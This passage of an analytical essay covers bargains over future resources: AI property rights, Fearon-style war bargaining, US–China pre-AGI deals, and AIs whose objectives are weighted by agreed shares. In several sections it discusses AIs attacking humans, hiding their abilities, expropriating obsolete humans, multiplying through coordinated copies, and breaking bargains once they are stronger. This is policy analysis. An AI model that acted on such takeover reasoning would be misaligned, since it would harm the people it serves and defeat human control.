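In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can trade repeatedly. An attack brings at most 5,000 and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

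The model leaves out the chance that trade ends for some other reason. If there is a chance *q* after each trade that the relationship ends, the expected total is 3/*q*, which is more than 5,000 only if *q* is below one in 1,667. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing later trades less would generally just mean that more of them were needed, but if *q* is above that threshold, no number of trades is enough. An AI that expects its owner to replace it soon would therefore have little reason to wait for the gains from later trades.

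Trust matters as well, because mutual attack remains an equilibrium: if one side is going to attack, the other should too. Suppose humans think there is a probability *p* that the AIs will attack at the outset, and that peaceful trade would bring humans 5,001 in all. Trading is the better choice only if

5,001(1 − *p*) > 5,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p*,

which requires *p* to be below about one in a thousand. If trade were worth 10,000, humans should trade even if the chance of an attack were as high as five in six. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights by law would show the AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

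They wouldn't give AI systems every right that people have. An AI that was free to improve itself could upset the balance of power, and one with full privacy could hide its abilities. They also oppose a right to reproduce, because copies that cooperated could soon outnumber humans and might no longer have reason to keep the peace. This is another reason, besides fairness, to limit copying.

### When humans have little to offer

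Trade prevents conflict only while each side has something the other wants. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs could still hire humans even if the AIs were better at everything. An AI that is short of computer chips may prefer to use them on its most valuable projects and pay people to maintain its servers. This is comparative advantage, which is also why a busy lawyer hires an accountant even if she could do her own taxes faster.

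They accept that the argument fails if the AI is short of something that people need to stay alive. An AI that is short of energy would rather do the maintenance itself and take the energy that humans use. This exception is a problem for anyone dividing up space, because the main resource there is the energy of stars.

A much stronger AI does not have to honour the bargain either. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Both expect 40 per cent from fighting, so they can agree on any division that gives each of them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 99 per cent, it expects 79.2 per cent from fighting, and humans can't hold more than 20.8 per cent without making war attractive to it. If it is certain to win and war would destroy only one part in 100,000, the limit for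 humans is one part in 100,000, a tenth of what they would get under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. Gains from trade would raise these limits, but there might not be any once AI is that much stronger.

Rights could help an AI to become that strong, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would forbid both and require AIs to disclose what they were doing. They argue that the risk is still worth taking, because their model predicts an immediate war if AIs have no rights. Their argument depends on that prediction being right. If humans could have kept control of the AI for another ten years without granting it anything, the rights would have made things worse.

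### Would AIs respect property for their own sake?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi expects AI systems that own property to leave human property alone, even if humans aren't useful, because taking it could put their own at risk. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

Assadi's example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next and stop working and investing. He cites Soviet Russia, where the economy collapsed after the Bolsheviks seized industry and farm produce, though he acknowledges that the world war and civil war also did great damage.

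Alaskans do useful work, however, and humans might not. Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, asked why AIs wouldn't simply dispossess everyone who produced nothing. Assadi replied that each generation of AI will expect a better one to replace it, so none will want a rule that takes property from the obsolete. Filan then imagined a group of AIs that does 60 per cent of all work and never becomes obsolete. Assadi thought it would still hesitate, because the weaker AIs that do the other 40 per cent might refuse to work for the same wages if they thought they would be dispossessed next.

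Filan pointed out that the stronger group could seize the weaker AIs' computers and run more copies of itself on them. Conquering Alaska wouldn't produce more Americans in the same way. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy their computers first, but he agreed that how easily they could do so is an open question.

People also take what they want from animals without worrying about the precedent. Assadi says this is because animals can't understand an offer. If ants could, we might hire them to clean pipes. He compares humans among advanced AIs to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who doesn't understand how Amazon works but whose property Amazon leaves alone. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because courts and police stronger than Amazon protect the seller.

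Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI gets so far ahead that no others matter. It could also fail if AIs coordinated so well that they could expropriate humans without fearing one another. Tasmania is the historical case that worries him most. British settlers there met people who had far simpler technology and no legal system in common with them. The settlers killed many of these people and removed the survivors.

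He thinks such a sudden leap is unlikely, and put the chance that AI would rapidly improve itself on existing chips at 5 to 10 per cent. He expected AIs to work alongside people for a long time first, partly because the systems of early 2026 were so uneven, excelling at programming contests but struggling to book flights. Gaps like that can close quickly, so they are weak evidence for a long transition.

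Copying is a less obvious threat to Assadi's argument, which depends on there being many different AIs with different owners and prospects. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies with the same goals might act as a single decision-maker. If one lineage did nearly all the work, its members would have no reason to fear one another, and few other AIs would be left to go on strike. Limiting how much of the economy one lineage could run would help preserve the variety of AIs.

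### Which systems would qualify, and who would collect

*Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post, suggests that humans could grant autonomy to AI agents that explicitly ask for it, including self-ownership and the right to make contracts. The post argues that such agents would then have less reason to deceive people. But a company that wanted to keep its AI could train it not to ask. Assadi would give property rights to AIs whose goals stay consistent across situations, a criterion that is harder to fake but also harder to check.

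Companies might see little point in building an AI that could keep its wages. Assadi replies that they would have to build one that wanted to pay them back, which would give them a commercial reason to solve alignment. He also suggests that the maker could be entitled to part of the AI's income.

If AI systems also received shares of space, a company could build a million loyal AIs that each qualified for a share and handed it to the company. Counting copies as one claimant wouldn't prevent this if the company trained each AI separately. It would be safer to let AI systems earn and own property but give them nothing at the start. Assadi in effect proposes this, as do Salib and Goldstein.

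Even then, AIs could end up with most of the property without breaking any law. If their wealth grew by 20 per cent a year and human wealth by 15, the same rates used earlier for large and small fortunes, AIs that started with 1 per cent of the total would own half after about 108 years. Humans would be far richer than today, but they would depend increasingly on laws that mattered more to AIs than to them.

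## Why a bargain may be worth more before the winner is known

Any division of space needs the consent of those strong enough to take more than it gives them, above all the leading AI powers. They may consent because fighting is destructive. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that, under fairly weak assumptions, there is always some division that both sides prefer to war.

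Suppose states A and B both want a territory that is worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and the war costs them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A can expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. If A's share under a peaceful settlement is *x*, both do better than by fighting whenever

*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

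In an example from Fearon, two people can split $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, so both gain from any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. Its width, $40 here, equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Risk-averse parties, who prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, would both prefer some splits to fighting even if fighting cost nothing.

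The result assumes that there is a true probability of winning, that neither side enjoys gambling, and that the parties can divide whatever they are fighting over. Fearon thinks states can divide almost anything if they add cash or other concessions, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. Stars are easy to divide, but computing power may be harder because it also affects who wins. In another paper, Fearon found that states bargaining over such resources can still avoid war through a series of small concessions, provided that a small transfer never changes the odds sharply. In a close race, the transfer of one more data centre might change them sharply.

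He argues that wars happen anyway mainly because leaders hide their strength to get better terms and because they can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) adds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down even when suitable divisions exist. Both sides could gain from a bargain if the winner kept it, but that doesn't show that the winner would keep it.

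### A gamble on who wins

Fearon's states bargain to avoid the cost of a war. States that bargain before they know who will win the race to transformative AI could also avoid the risk of losing it. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, records his advice to start collaborating early, while nobody knows who will benefit most. He saw that this would be hard, because few people would yet think the project important. Bostrom and colleagues later recommended something like an insurance scheme, since most people value extra wealth less the more they have. They thought the same was true of power, because most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives.

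Forethought's March 2026 paper on early agreements illustrates this idea with a model in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both value resources by their logarithm to base 10, so they value every tenfold increase equally, whether it is from 10 units to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

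If the United States wins with probability *p*, the value it expects from having no deal is

*p* × log₁₀(10,000) + (1 − *p*) × log₁₀(1) = 4*p*.

Its certainty equivalent is the sure amount that it values exactly as much as this gamble. That is the number whose logarithm is 4*p*, or 10^(4*p*). China wins with probability 1 − *p*, so its certainty equivalent is 10^(4(1 − *p*)). The surplus is whatever remains of the 10,000 units once each side has received its certainty equivalent:

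*S*(*p*) = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*)).

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At even odds, the gamble yields about 5,000 units on average, but each side would trade it for any guaranteed amount above 100. Both sides prefer an equal split to the gamble as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent. Outside that range, a deal is still possible, but it would be very unequal. With a 99 per cent chance of winning, the United States would insist on at least 91 per cent of everything.

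### What waiting costs

As AI advances, both sides will learn more about who is likely to win. If they reason well, they can't expect their estimate to rise or fall on average, because they would already have adjusted it. But a move towards certainty reduces the surplus from a bargain by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. (In mathematical terms, the probability is a martingale and the surplus is a concave function of it.) The expected surplus therefore shrinks with time, whatever the odds are today.

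Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning, which makes the surplus 8,409 units. A year from now, its chance will be either 65 or 95 per cent, with equal probability. The surplus will then be 9,577 or 3,689, an average of 6,633.

The side that is ahead may still want to wait. If the two countries always split the surplus equally, the United States would get 5,789 units by signing today and an average of 6,670 by signing next year. China would get 4,211 today and an average of 3,330 next year. Forethought answers that China could offer better terms for an immediate signature. In this example, giving the United States 6,700 units and China 3,300 today would suit both sides better than waiting.

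The fall in the surplus overstates the harm of a short delay, however. A deal signed next year would still divide all 10,000 units, so waiting only makes the terms uncertain. In certainty equivalents, the prospect of signing next year is worth about 6,503 units to the United States and 2,981 to China. Together they lose 516 units by waiting, much less than the 1,776-unit fall in the expected surplus. If they never sign, they lose the whole surplus of 8,409 units. The best reason to hurry is therefore that one side might win before they reach an agreement.

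Close races also tempt both sides to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing states and finds that they are most tempted to sprint ahead by cutting corners when they are evenly matched, which is also when Forethought's surplus is largest. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and suggests that the incentive to sign an agreement may depend sensitively on the gap, but nobody knows how to convert a seven-month lead into a probability of winning.

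A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* would much prefer that the two countries agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to do it safely. If such a pause held, each country's odds of winning would probably also change more slowly, and the parties could negotiate over shares with less urgency.

### When both sides expect to win

In Forethought's model, both sides agree on the odds of winning. But a revolution in AI could cause "pervasive uncertainty about the balance of power", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and each side may be optimistic about its own chances.

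If each side thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, each will want at least 3,981 units. Together they want about 7,960, so a deal is still possible. At 95 per cent each, they want about 12,600, which is more than there is to divide. A deal is possible only up to about 92.5 per cent each. In Fearon's $100 example, where neither side minds risk, the limit is only 70 per cent, at which point each side values fighting at $50.

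Fearon argues that rational leaders would agree on the odds if they had the same information, so any disagreement between them must come from secrets. Sharing the secrets could settle the disagreement, but a government that reveals a weakness will get worse terms, and one that claims a hidden strength may be bluffing. Inspections could help, but *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, acknowledges that a state may prefer an arms race to inspections that threaten its security.

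### How afraid of losing are they?

The logarithm accounts for most of the surplus in Forethought's model. For a simpler example in the same paper, Forethought uses the square root of resources, which implies a milder dislike of risk. Putting other attitudes to risk into the US–China model gives very different results:

| How both sides value resources | Surplus at even odds | Surplus at 90% | Highest confidence both can have and still agree |
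|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 9,800 | 6,016 | 92% |
| Square root | 4,900 | 1,763 | 70% |
| In proportion to the amount | None | None | 50% |

The last row describes risk-neutral parties, who care only about their average payoff. At even odds, each values the race at about 5,000 units, so a deal benefits them only by avoiding losses from conflict. Those losses could be large. *The Manhattan Trap* predicts that a race would provoke conflict between great powers and endanger even the winning state. If that conflict destroyed a fifth of all resources, as the war does in Salib and Goldstein's example, a deal would save 2,000 units.

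The risk of an AI catastrophe would have a similar effect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* takes 15 per cent as a reasonable estimate of that risk. If a catastrophe left both sides with nothing, each would expect 4,250 units from the race, leaving a surplus of 1,500. They would gain this surplus only if the deal also removed the risk. An agreement to share the stars wouldn't remove it if both sides kept building as fast as before.

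The model's results also depend heavily on how much the loser keeps. With logarithmic values, falling to zero would be infinitely bad, so even a tiny chance of it would make a side accept almost any terms. A deal is worth less if both sides expect the winner to be merciful. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a strategy in which the United States would choose not to threaten its adversaries' existence, even if AI gave it the power to overwhelm them. If rivals believed that the winner would keep 9,000 units and leave the loser 1,000, a race at even odds would be worth 3,000 units to each, and the surplus from a deal would drop from 9,800 to 4,000. Such reassurance would make a race less frightening but would also give both sides less reason to negotiate.

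Forethought also favours early bargains because it likens them to choices behind the veil of ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that people behind such a veil who maximise their expected utility would agree on whatever maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility. Once the parties know who is stronger, the terms will mostly reflect that strength. Forethought also thinks two surviving systems would be better than one, since a single autocrat could impose parochial values on everybody and leave them nowhere to go.

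Forethought accepts that the veil of ignorance is only partial. The American and Chinese governments know which countries they govern, and an equal split between them would give everything to about a fifth of humanity. Other countries would share the danger of a race without having a say in the bargain. Forethought suggests that the parties could spend some of the surplus on things that benefit everyone, but nothing in the model would make them do so.

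### Bets on the size of the total

Another kind of bargain depends on how much there will be to divide. People may not know, for example, whether governments will ever auction stars or sunlight to private buyers, so someone who minds this risk could buy insurance from someone who doesn't.

In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob will each own 100 units of resources if the total turns out large and 10 if it turns out small, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie is risk-neutral, while Bob values resources by their logarithm. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if the total is large and that she will give him 8 if it is small.

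| | Large total | Small total | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie without a deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Bob without a deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

On average, Bob now gets 44 units rather than 55, but he prefers this because he is better off in the bad case. He can't insure himself completely, because in the small world he and Annie have only 20 units between them. A house insurer can pay one customer's claim out of other customers' premiums, but a small total hurts everyone at once.

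Annie ends up with 65 per cent of the large total. If many people made bargains like this, people who don't mind risk would own most of space in the futures where there is a lot of it to own. That could suit a philanthropist who wants to help as many people as possible, which Forethought counts as an advantage, but it would also suit anyone else with very large ambitions.

Parties with the same attitude to risk can still gain from a bargain if they value resources more in different circumstances. Forethought gives the example of Clara, who cares more than David about owning resources if they turn out to be useful for relieving the suffering of wild animals. David could agree to pay her in that case and receive something from her otherwise. Philanthropists who want to influence AI can already do something similar by buying options on AI companies, which would pay most if progress were fast,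 when the money would be most needed.

### Bets on moral questions

Two people could also bet on the answer to a moral question. In Forethought's example, there is a 10 per cent chance that a totalist theory, which judges outcomes by total wellbeing, is correct. If it is, each unit of resources can do 100 times as much good. Ava wants to do as much good as possible, while Ben values resources equally in either case. Both are risk-neutral and start with 50 units. Ben agrees to give Ava all his units if the theory is correct, in return for 6 of hers if it is not.

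| | Theory correct (10%) | Theory incorrect (90%) | Expected value to that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava without a deal | 50 | 50 | 545 |
| Ben without a deal | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ava with the deal | 100 | 44 | 1,039.6 |
| Ben with the deal | 0 | 56 | 50.4 |

At fair odds, Ava would give up about 5.6 of her units for Ben's 50, so he makes a small profit and she nearly doubles the good she expects to do. But this assumes Ben doesn't mind risk. If he valued resources by their logarithm, as Bob does in the earlier example, he would never trade away his last unit.

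Ava can't do much better than this with Ben alone, because he has only 50 units to sell. Two great powers of similar size face the same limit. However strongly one of them feels about a moral question, trading with the other can at most roughly double its resources in the case it cares about.

In a large market where few people shared her concern, Ava could sell all 50 units that she would own if the theory is incorrect. At odds of nine to one, they would buy 450 units in the other case, giving her 500 in all. The good she expects to do would rise to 5,000, about 9.2 times what it was without trade. In general, if the important case has probability *q* and makes resources *m* times as valuable, betting everything on it multiplies her expected impact by

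*m*/(*qm* + 1 − *q*).

As *m* grows, the gain approaches 1/*q*, which is 10 in the example. Even if Ava thought resources would do a million times as much good, her gain couldn't exceed a factor of ten, because nobody will sell her a claim on a one-in-ten event at better than fair odds. The gain is largest for views she thinks are unlikely but enormously important, and small for views she thinks are probably right.

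Forethought suggests that Ava and Ben let an AI model decide who won. They would choose a model from a developer they both trust and agree beforehand on the question, the date and some tests of the model's fairness. The model could rule for either of them or cancel the bet. They might also build the bet into an AI that manages resources for both. Either way, the developer would have great influence over the outcome, since how it trains the model could affect the model's answers to moral questions. Ava might also regret her terms well before any verdict if she decided she had misunderstood the question.

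### Abundance as a reason not to grab

Drexler reached a similar conclusion about sharing by considering how much there would be to share. In his 2018 EA Global talk, he assumed that the value people place on resources grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount. He argued that when there is vastly more to share, trying to take everything gains little even if it works, and creates a conflict that might otherwise not happen.

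To see how strong this effect could be, suppose two parties hold one unit each. Each can either accept half of a larger total or try to seize all of it, keeping only its original unit if it fails.

| Growth in the total | Half is worth | All of it is worth | Chance of success that would justify grabbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| By half, to 3 units | 0.18 | 0.48 | 37% |
| A thousandfold, to 2,000 | 3.00 | 3.30 | 91% |
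| A millionfold, to 2 million | 6.00 | 6.30 | 95% |

Taking everything instead of half always adds 0.30 to the logarithm, but a party that tries it risks losing more as its peaceful share grows. Drexler called the region where everybody gains enormously "Paretotopia". Billionaires there could remain the richest and build starships, while even the poorest would have orbital spacecraft. He thought the main obstacle was that serious policy discussion didn't yet include such abundance, and that governments would keep competing as if resources were scarce unless someone prepared an alternative before the change became obvious.

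Bostrom and colleagues give a more modest example of abundance. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, which takes only about six doublings, 5 per cent of it would be enough to pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. They argue that it would then matter much less whether a very rich state gives away 1 per cent or 10 per cent than whether it gives anything at all.

Peterson and colleagues cite Jaan Tallinn's figure of 50 star systems per person from a single galaxy. This implies a galaxy of about 400 billion stars, so each share is two to four times as large as the equal shares of the Milky Way given earlier. Any of these shares would be a fortune by present standards.

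But if the value of resources grows with their logarithm, one galaxy is still worth considerably less than all of them. By Ord's estimates, going from humanity's present energy use to the whole output of the Milky Way takes between 24 and 25 tenfold increases, and reaching the output of every accessible galaxy takes nine more. On that scale, the Milky Way is worth about 73 per cent as much as everything. People would be almost indifferent to the rest only if they lost interest in extra resources even faster than the logarithm implies. Most people probably would, if they were thinking only of their own comfort.

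### Aims that never reach satiety

Some aims have no such limit. MacAskill distinguishes bounded views of what makes the future valuable from unbounded ones, on which more resources can always make it better. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible could use a second galaxy just as well as the first. So could someone who agrees with the critic of *AI 2040* that years of life grow in proportion to resources. For such people, a 50 per cent chance of getting everything is as good as getting half for certain. In the two-party example, a chance of success above 25 per cent would justify grabbing when the total is 3 units. The threshold rises to about 50 per cent when the total is 2,000, and never goes above 50 however large the total becomes.

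A government that wants supremacy is harder still to satisfy. It might prefer 100 units for itself and one for its rival to 5,000 units each, and no amount of growth can make both countries supreme. Fearon doubts that many leaders have wanted to gamble their state's survival on a war, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. That is somewhat reassuring, but it concerns leaders who stood to lose their countries. Leaders might take more risks if they expected the loser to live comfortably.

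People with unlimited aims can still gain from agreeing, because they avoid losses from conflict and may want different stars. They can also gain by insuring more cautious people, as Annie did. In Forethought's model, suppose the odds are even and the United States values resources in proportion to their amount, while China still values them by their logarithm. The United States would refuse anything less than half of the total, but China would accept as little as 101 units, which leaves a surplus of about 4,900 units.

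The settlement could therefore give the United States anywhere from half to 99 per cent of all resources. China would have good reason to pretend that it, too, would always want more.

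## Writing agreed shares into an AI's objective

Parties that agree on shares can put the agreement into effect by building a joint AI and writing the shares into its objective as weights. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considered two nations that might do this. He hoped they would be less likely to race if they could share an AI on terms that suited both.

### A fixed weighted sum

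Economists describe what someone wants with a utility function. It gives every outcome a number, chosen so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered an observer who chooses in this way on behalf of a group whose members do the same. Everyone agrees about the odds, and the observer prefers one option to another whenever every member does. Harsanyi proved that the observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. For an AI with two principals, this means

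U = w<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub>,

and the principals have only the two weights to bargain over.

Each principal's share of resources depends on how the principals value resources, as well as on the weights. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If each principal's utility is the logarithm of its resources, the AI gives them 60 and 40 per cent. If utility is the square root of resources, the split is 69 to 31. If utility is proportional to resources, the first principal gets everything, because each unit adds more to the weighted sum when that principal holds it. Principals with unlimited aims would therefore do better to fix the division of resources directly.

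The weights also mean little until the principals choose a common scale. Multiplying all of one principal's utilities by ten leaves its preferences unchanged but makes them count ten times as much in the AI's objective. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Harsanyi claimed to have given utilitarianism a new foundation, and the economist Amartya Sen replied that Harsanyi's theorems were hardly relevant to social ethics. Two governments can ignore that dispute if their weights only record a bargain. But they can't use the theorem to choose the bargain because, as Critch points out, an AI that serves only one of them is also Pareto-optimal.

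### When principals disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result requires the principals to agree about the odds. Critch showed that if they don't, fixed weights can rule out a plan that both prefer to an equal split. Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate this in *Servant of Many Masters* with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

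If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights can't follow the second plan. It gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below a third, halves the cake if her weight is between a third and two-thirds, and gives her the whole cake if her weight is above two-thirds. At exactly a third or two-thirds, the robot could let the colour break the tie, but one of them would still expect at most 20.

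Critch worked out what a Pareto-optimal AI has to do instead. After it has made observations *o*, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

w<sub>1</sub> P<sub>1</sub>(*o*) E<sub>1</sub>[U<sub>1</sub> | *o*, *a*] + w<sub>2</sub> P<sub>2</sub>(*o*) E<sub>2</sub>[U<sub>2</sub> | *o*, *a*].

Here P<sub>1</sub>(*o*) is the probability that the first principal assigned in advance to those observations, given the AI's earlier actions. E<sub>1</sub> is the utility that this principal would expect from the action, given its own beliefs and the observations. The AI therefore multiplies each principal's starting weight by how well that principal predicted what the AI observed.

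The proof uses only basic mathematics:

1. The AI can pick between plans at random before it starts, so any average of two achievable results is also achievable. If each plan is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, the points fill a shape without dents. Pareto-optimal plans lie on its upper right edge, and each of them maximises w<sub>1</sub>E<sub>1</sub>[U<sub>1</sub>] + w<sub>2</sub>E<sub>2</sub>[U<sub>2</sub>] for some pair of weights.
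2. Now imagine that a coin toss decides both how the world works and whom the AI should serve. With probability w<sub>1</sub>, Alice is right about the world and the AI should serve her. With probability w<sub>2</sub>, the same is true of Bob. A plan's average payoff in this imaginary world equals the weighted sum in step 1, so the same plans are best.
3. An AI in the imaginary world would use its observations to work out how the coin fell. By Bayes's rule, the probability that it fell for Alice is proportional to w<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub>(*o*), and for Bob to w<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>(*o*). These are the new weights.

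If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P<sub>1</sub>(*o*) and P<sub>2</sub>(*o*) are always equal, so the weights never change. Harsanyi's formula is this special case.

In the 2018 conference paper *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell tested this on a small grid. Two principals wanted an agent to reach different squares and disagreed about whether its moves were predictable or random. The agent came to favour whichever principal's model better explained what it observed.

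### Weights of nine to one

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights in the objective of an AI that will manage all the resources within reach. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that an early survey will find microbes elsewhere in the solar system, and Bob thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. If the survey finds them, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. If it doesn't, the ratio is 1 to 9.

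If Alice and Bob both value resources by their logarithm, each gets a share equal to their weight, so whoever was right gets 90 per cent. Alice thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of being right, so she values this arrangement as much as a guaranteed 0.9<sup>0.9</sup> × 0.1<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 72 per cent, of everything. Bob is equally confident in his own view, and his figure is the same. Both therefore prefer the shifting weights to a guaranteed half.

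But the two certainty equivalents add up to 144 per cent of what exists, so at least one must be wrong. The table shows what the arrangement is worth, as a sure share of the total, for different true chances of finding microbes.

| True chance of finding microbes | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 12% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 12% | 72% |

If the true chance is between 27 and 73 per cent, Alice and Bob both do worse than they would with a fixed half. Alice does better only if the chance is above that range, and Bob only if it is below.

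For this reason, some economists doubt that such agreements are real improvements. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that trade based on different tastes is plainly desirable, because tastes can't be wrong, but that trade based on incompatible beliefs may only show that somebody is mistaken. They would count a change as an improvement only if a single set of beliefs could lead everyone to prefer it. Alice and Bob's arrangement fails this test, since no probability is both above 73 and below 27 per cent. Philippe Mongin called this kind of unanimity spurious, and Xiangyu Qu cites the similar case of two people who agree to a duel because each expects to win.

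Critch would reply that his principals have already heard each other out and still disagree. If Bob suspected that Alice had seen evidence he hadn't, he would do better to trade for her information, perhaps by giving up some of his weight. That defence is fair for two well-informed people, but it doesn't apply to governments that hide their strength from each other.

Shifting weights could still make a deal possible when both sides are too optimistic to agree on fixed shares. In Forethought's model of the United States and China, no fixed division is possible if each is 95 per cent sure of winning, because each wants at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units. Suppose they instead build a joint AI that later judges which of them would have won and gives that country 95 per cent. Each expects the verdict to go its way and values the prospect at about 8,200 units, so both would sign. The loser would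 get 500 units, compared with 1 if it had lost an actual race. However, the AI would have to judge a race that never took place, and the loser could always dispute the verdict.

### Would the loser still accept the result?

Once the survey has found microbes, Bob has a tenth of the resources. He agreed to the risk, but he would still much rather have half, and Alice's correct forecast doesn't make her aims any better than his. Critch and Russell think that such contracts could make negotiations more successful if the principals still uphold them after the AI has settled the bets. If Bob can still switch the AI off, he may use that power to demand new terms.

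A minimum share would reduce the temptation. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that neither may end up with less than a quarter. The winner then gets 75 per cent instead of 90, and the loser gets 25 instead of 10. Each values the arrangement beforehand at 67 per cent of everything instead of 72, so they lose little of what they hoped to gain. In comments that the NeurIPS conference published with the 2018 paper, one reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto-optimality anyway, and thought they often prefer a fair result to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

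A minimum share matters more if the AI keeps observing for a long time. Suppose Alice gives some recurring event a 60 per cent chance each time, Bob gives it 40 per cent, and neither learns from experience. If it happens 60 times in 100, Alice's weight will be about 3,300 times Bob's, even though they never disagreed very strongly. If Bob had initially given Alice's whole view a 10 per cent chance of being right, his weight could never have fallen below a tenth of hers. A principal who gives an event no chance loses all their weight if it happens.

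The arrangement also gives people a reason to lie about their beliefs. In the microbe example, Alice does best by claiming to be only 63 per cent sure. She then gets 86 per cent of the resources if the survey finds microbes and 29 per cent if it doesn't. Given her real beliefs, that is worth as much to her as a guaranteed 77 per cent, compared with 72 per cent if she is honest. Her lie lowers the equivalent figure for Bob from 72 to 60 per cent. Another reviewer hoped the arrangement would not create this incentive, since principals gain by supplying an accurate model of the world. Critch lists the incentive among the problems he had not solved.

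### Goods that everyone values a little

If each principal cares only about its own comfort or projects, separate shares work well, and nobody has to explain their wishes to a joint AI. Separate shares work badly when many people want the same thing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses things that people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit, such as less poverty in distant countries.

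Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each person can fill theirs with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values any galaxy of civilisations at 1 and a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000. Each gets 1,000 if they all simulate themselves, but a million if they all choose civilisations.

But no owner has a reason to switch alone. An owner who keeps simulating herself while the others switch gets 1,000,999, slightly more than if she joined them. A joint AI that gave everyone equal weight would avoid this problem without any contract, because a galaxy of civilisations adds a million to the sum of utilities, while a galaxy of simulations adds only 1,000.

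Forethought doubts that contracts between separate owners could do as well. They might all promise to pay if at least 90 per cent of people sign, but each would hope that enough others signed without them. Forethought calculates that, among 100 million people, the contract would take effect 99 per cent of the time if each person valued a dollar spent on the shared good a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on themselves. If they valued it a hundred-thousandth as much, the chance would fall to 0.001 per cent, even though each signer would be paying $1 for a benefit worth $900 to them. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to pay. Forethought therefore prefers wide ownership combined with a government that can tax.

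A second example allows for ordinary needs. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, and each person's utility is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)*g*,

where *x* is what they spend on basic needs, *y* is what they spend on private projects, and *g* is everybody's total spending on the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
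| One owner of everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion equal owners, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion equal owners, together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

A dollar spent on the shared good is worth almost nothing to any one person, but across ten billion people its value adds up to 0.05, twice that of a dollar spent on a private project. Acting together raises each person's utility from 260 to about 505. If there were fewer than five billion people, they would spend nothing on the shared good even with perfect coordination.

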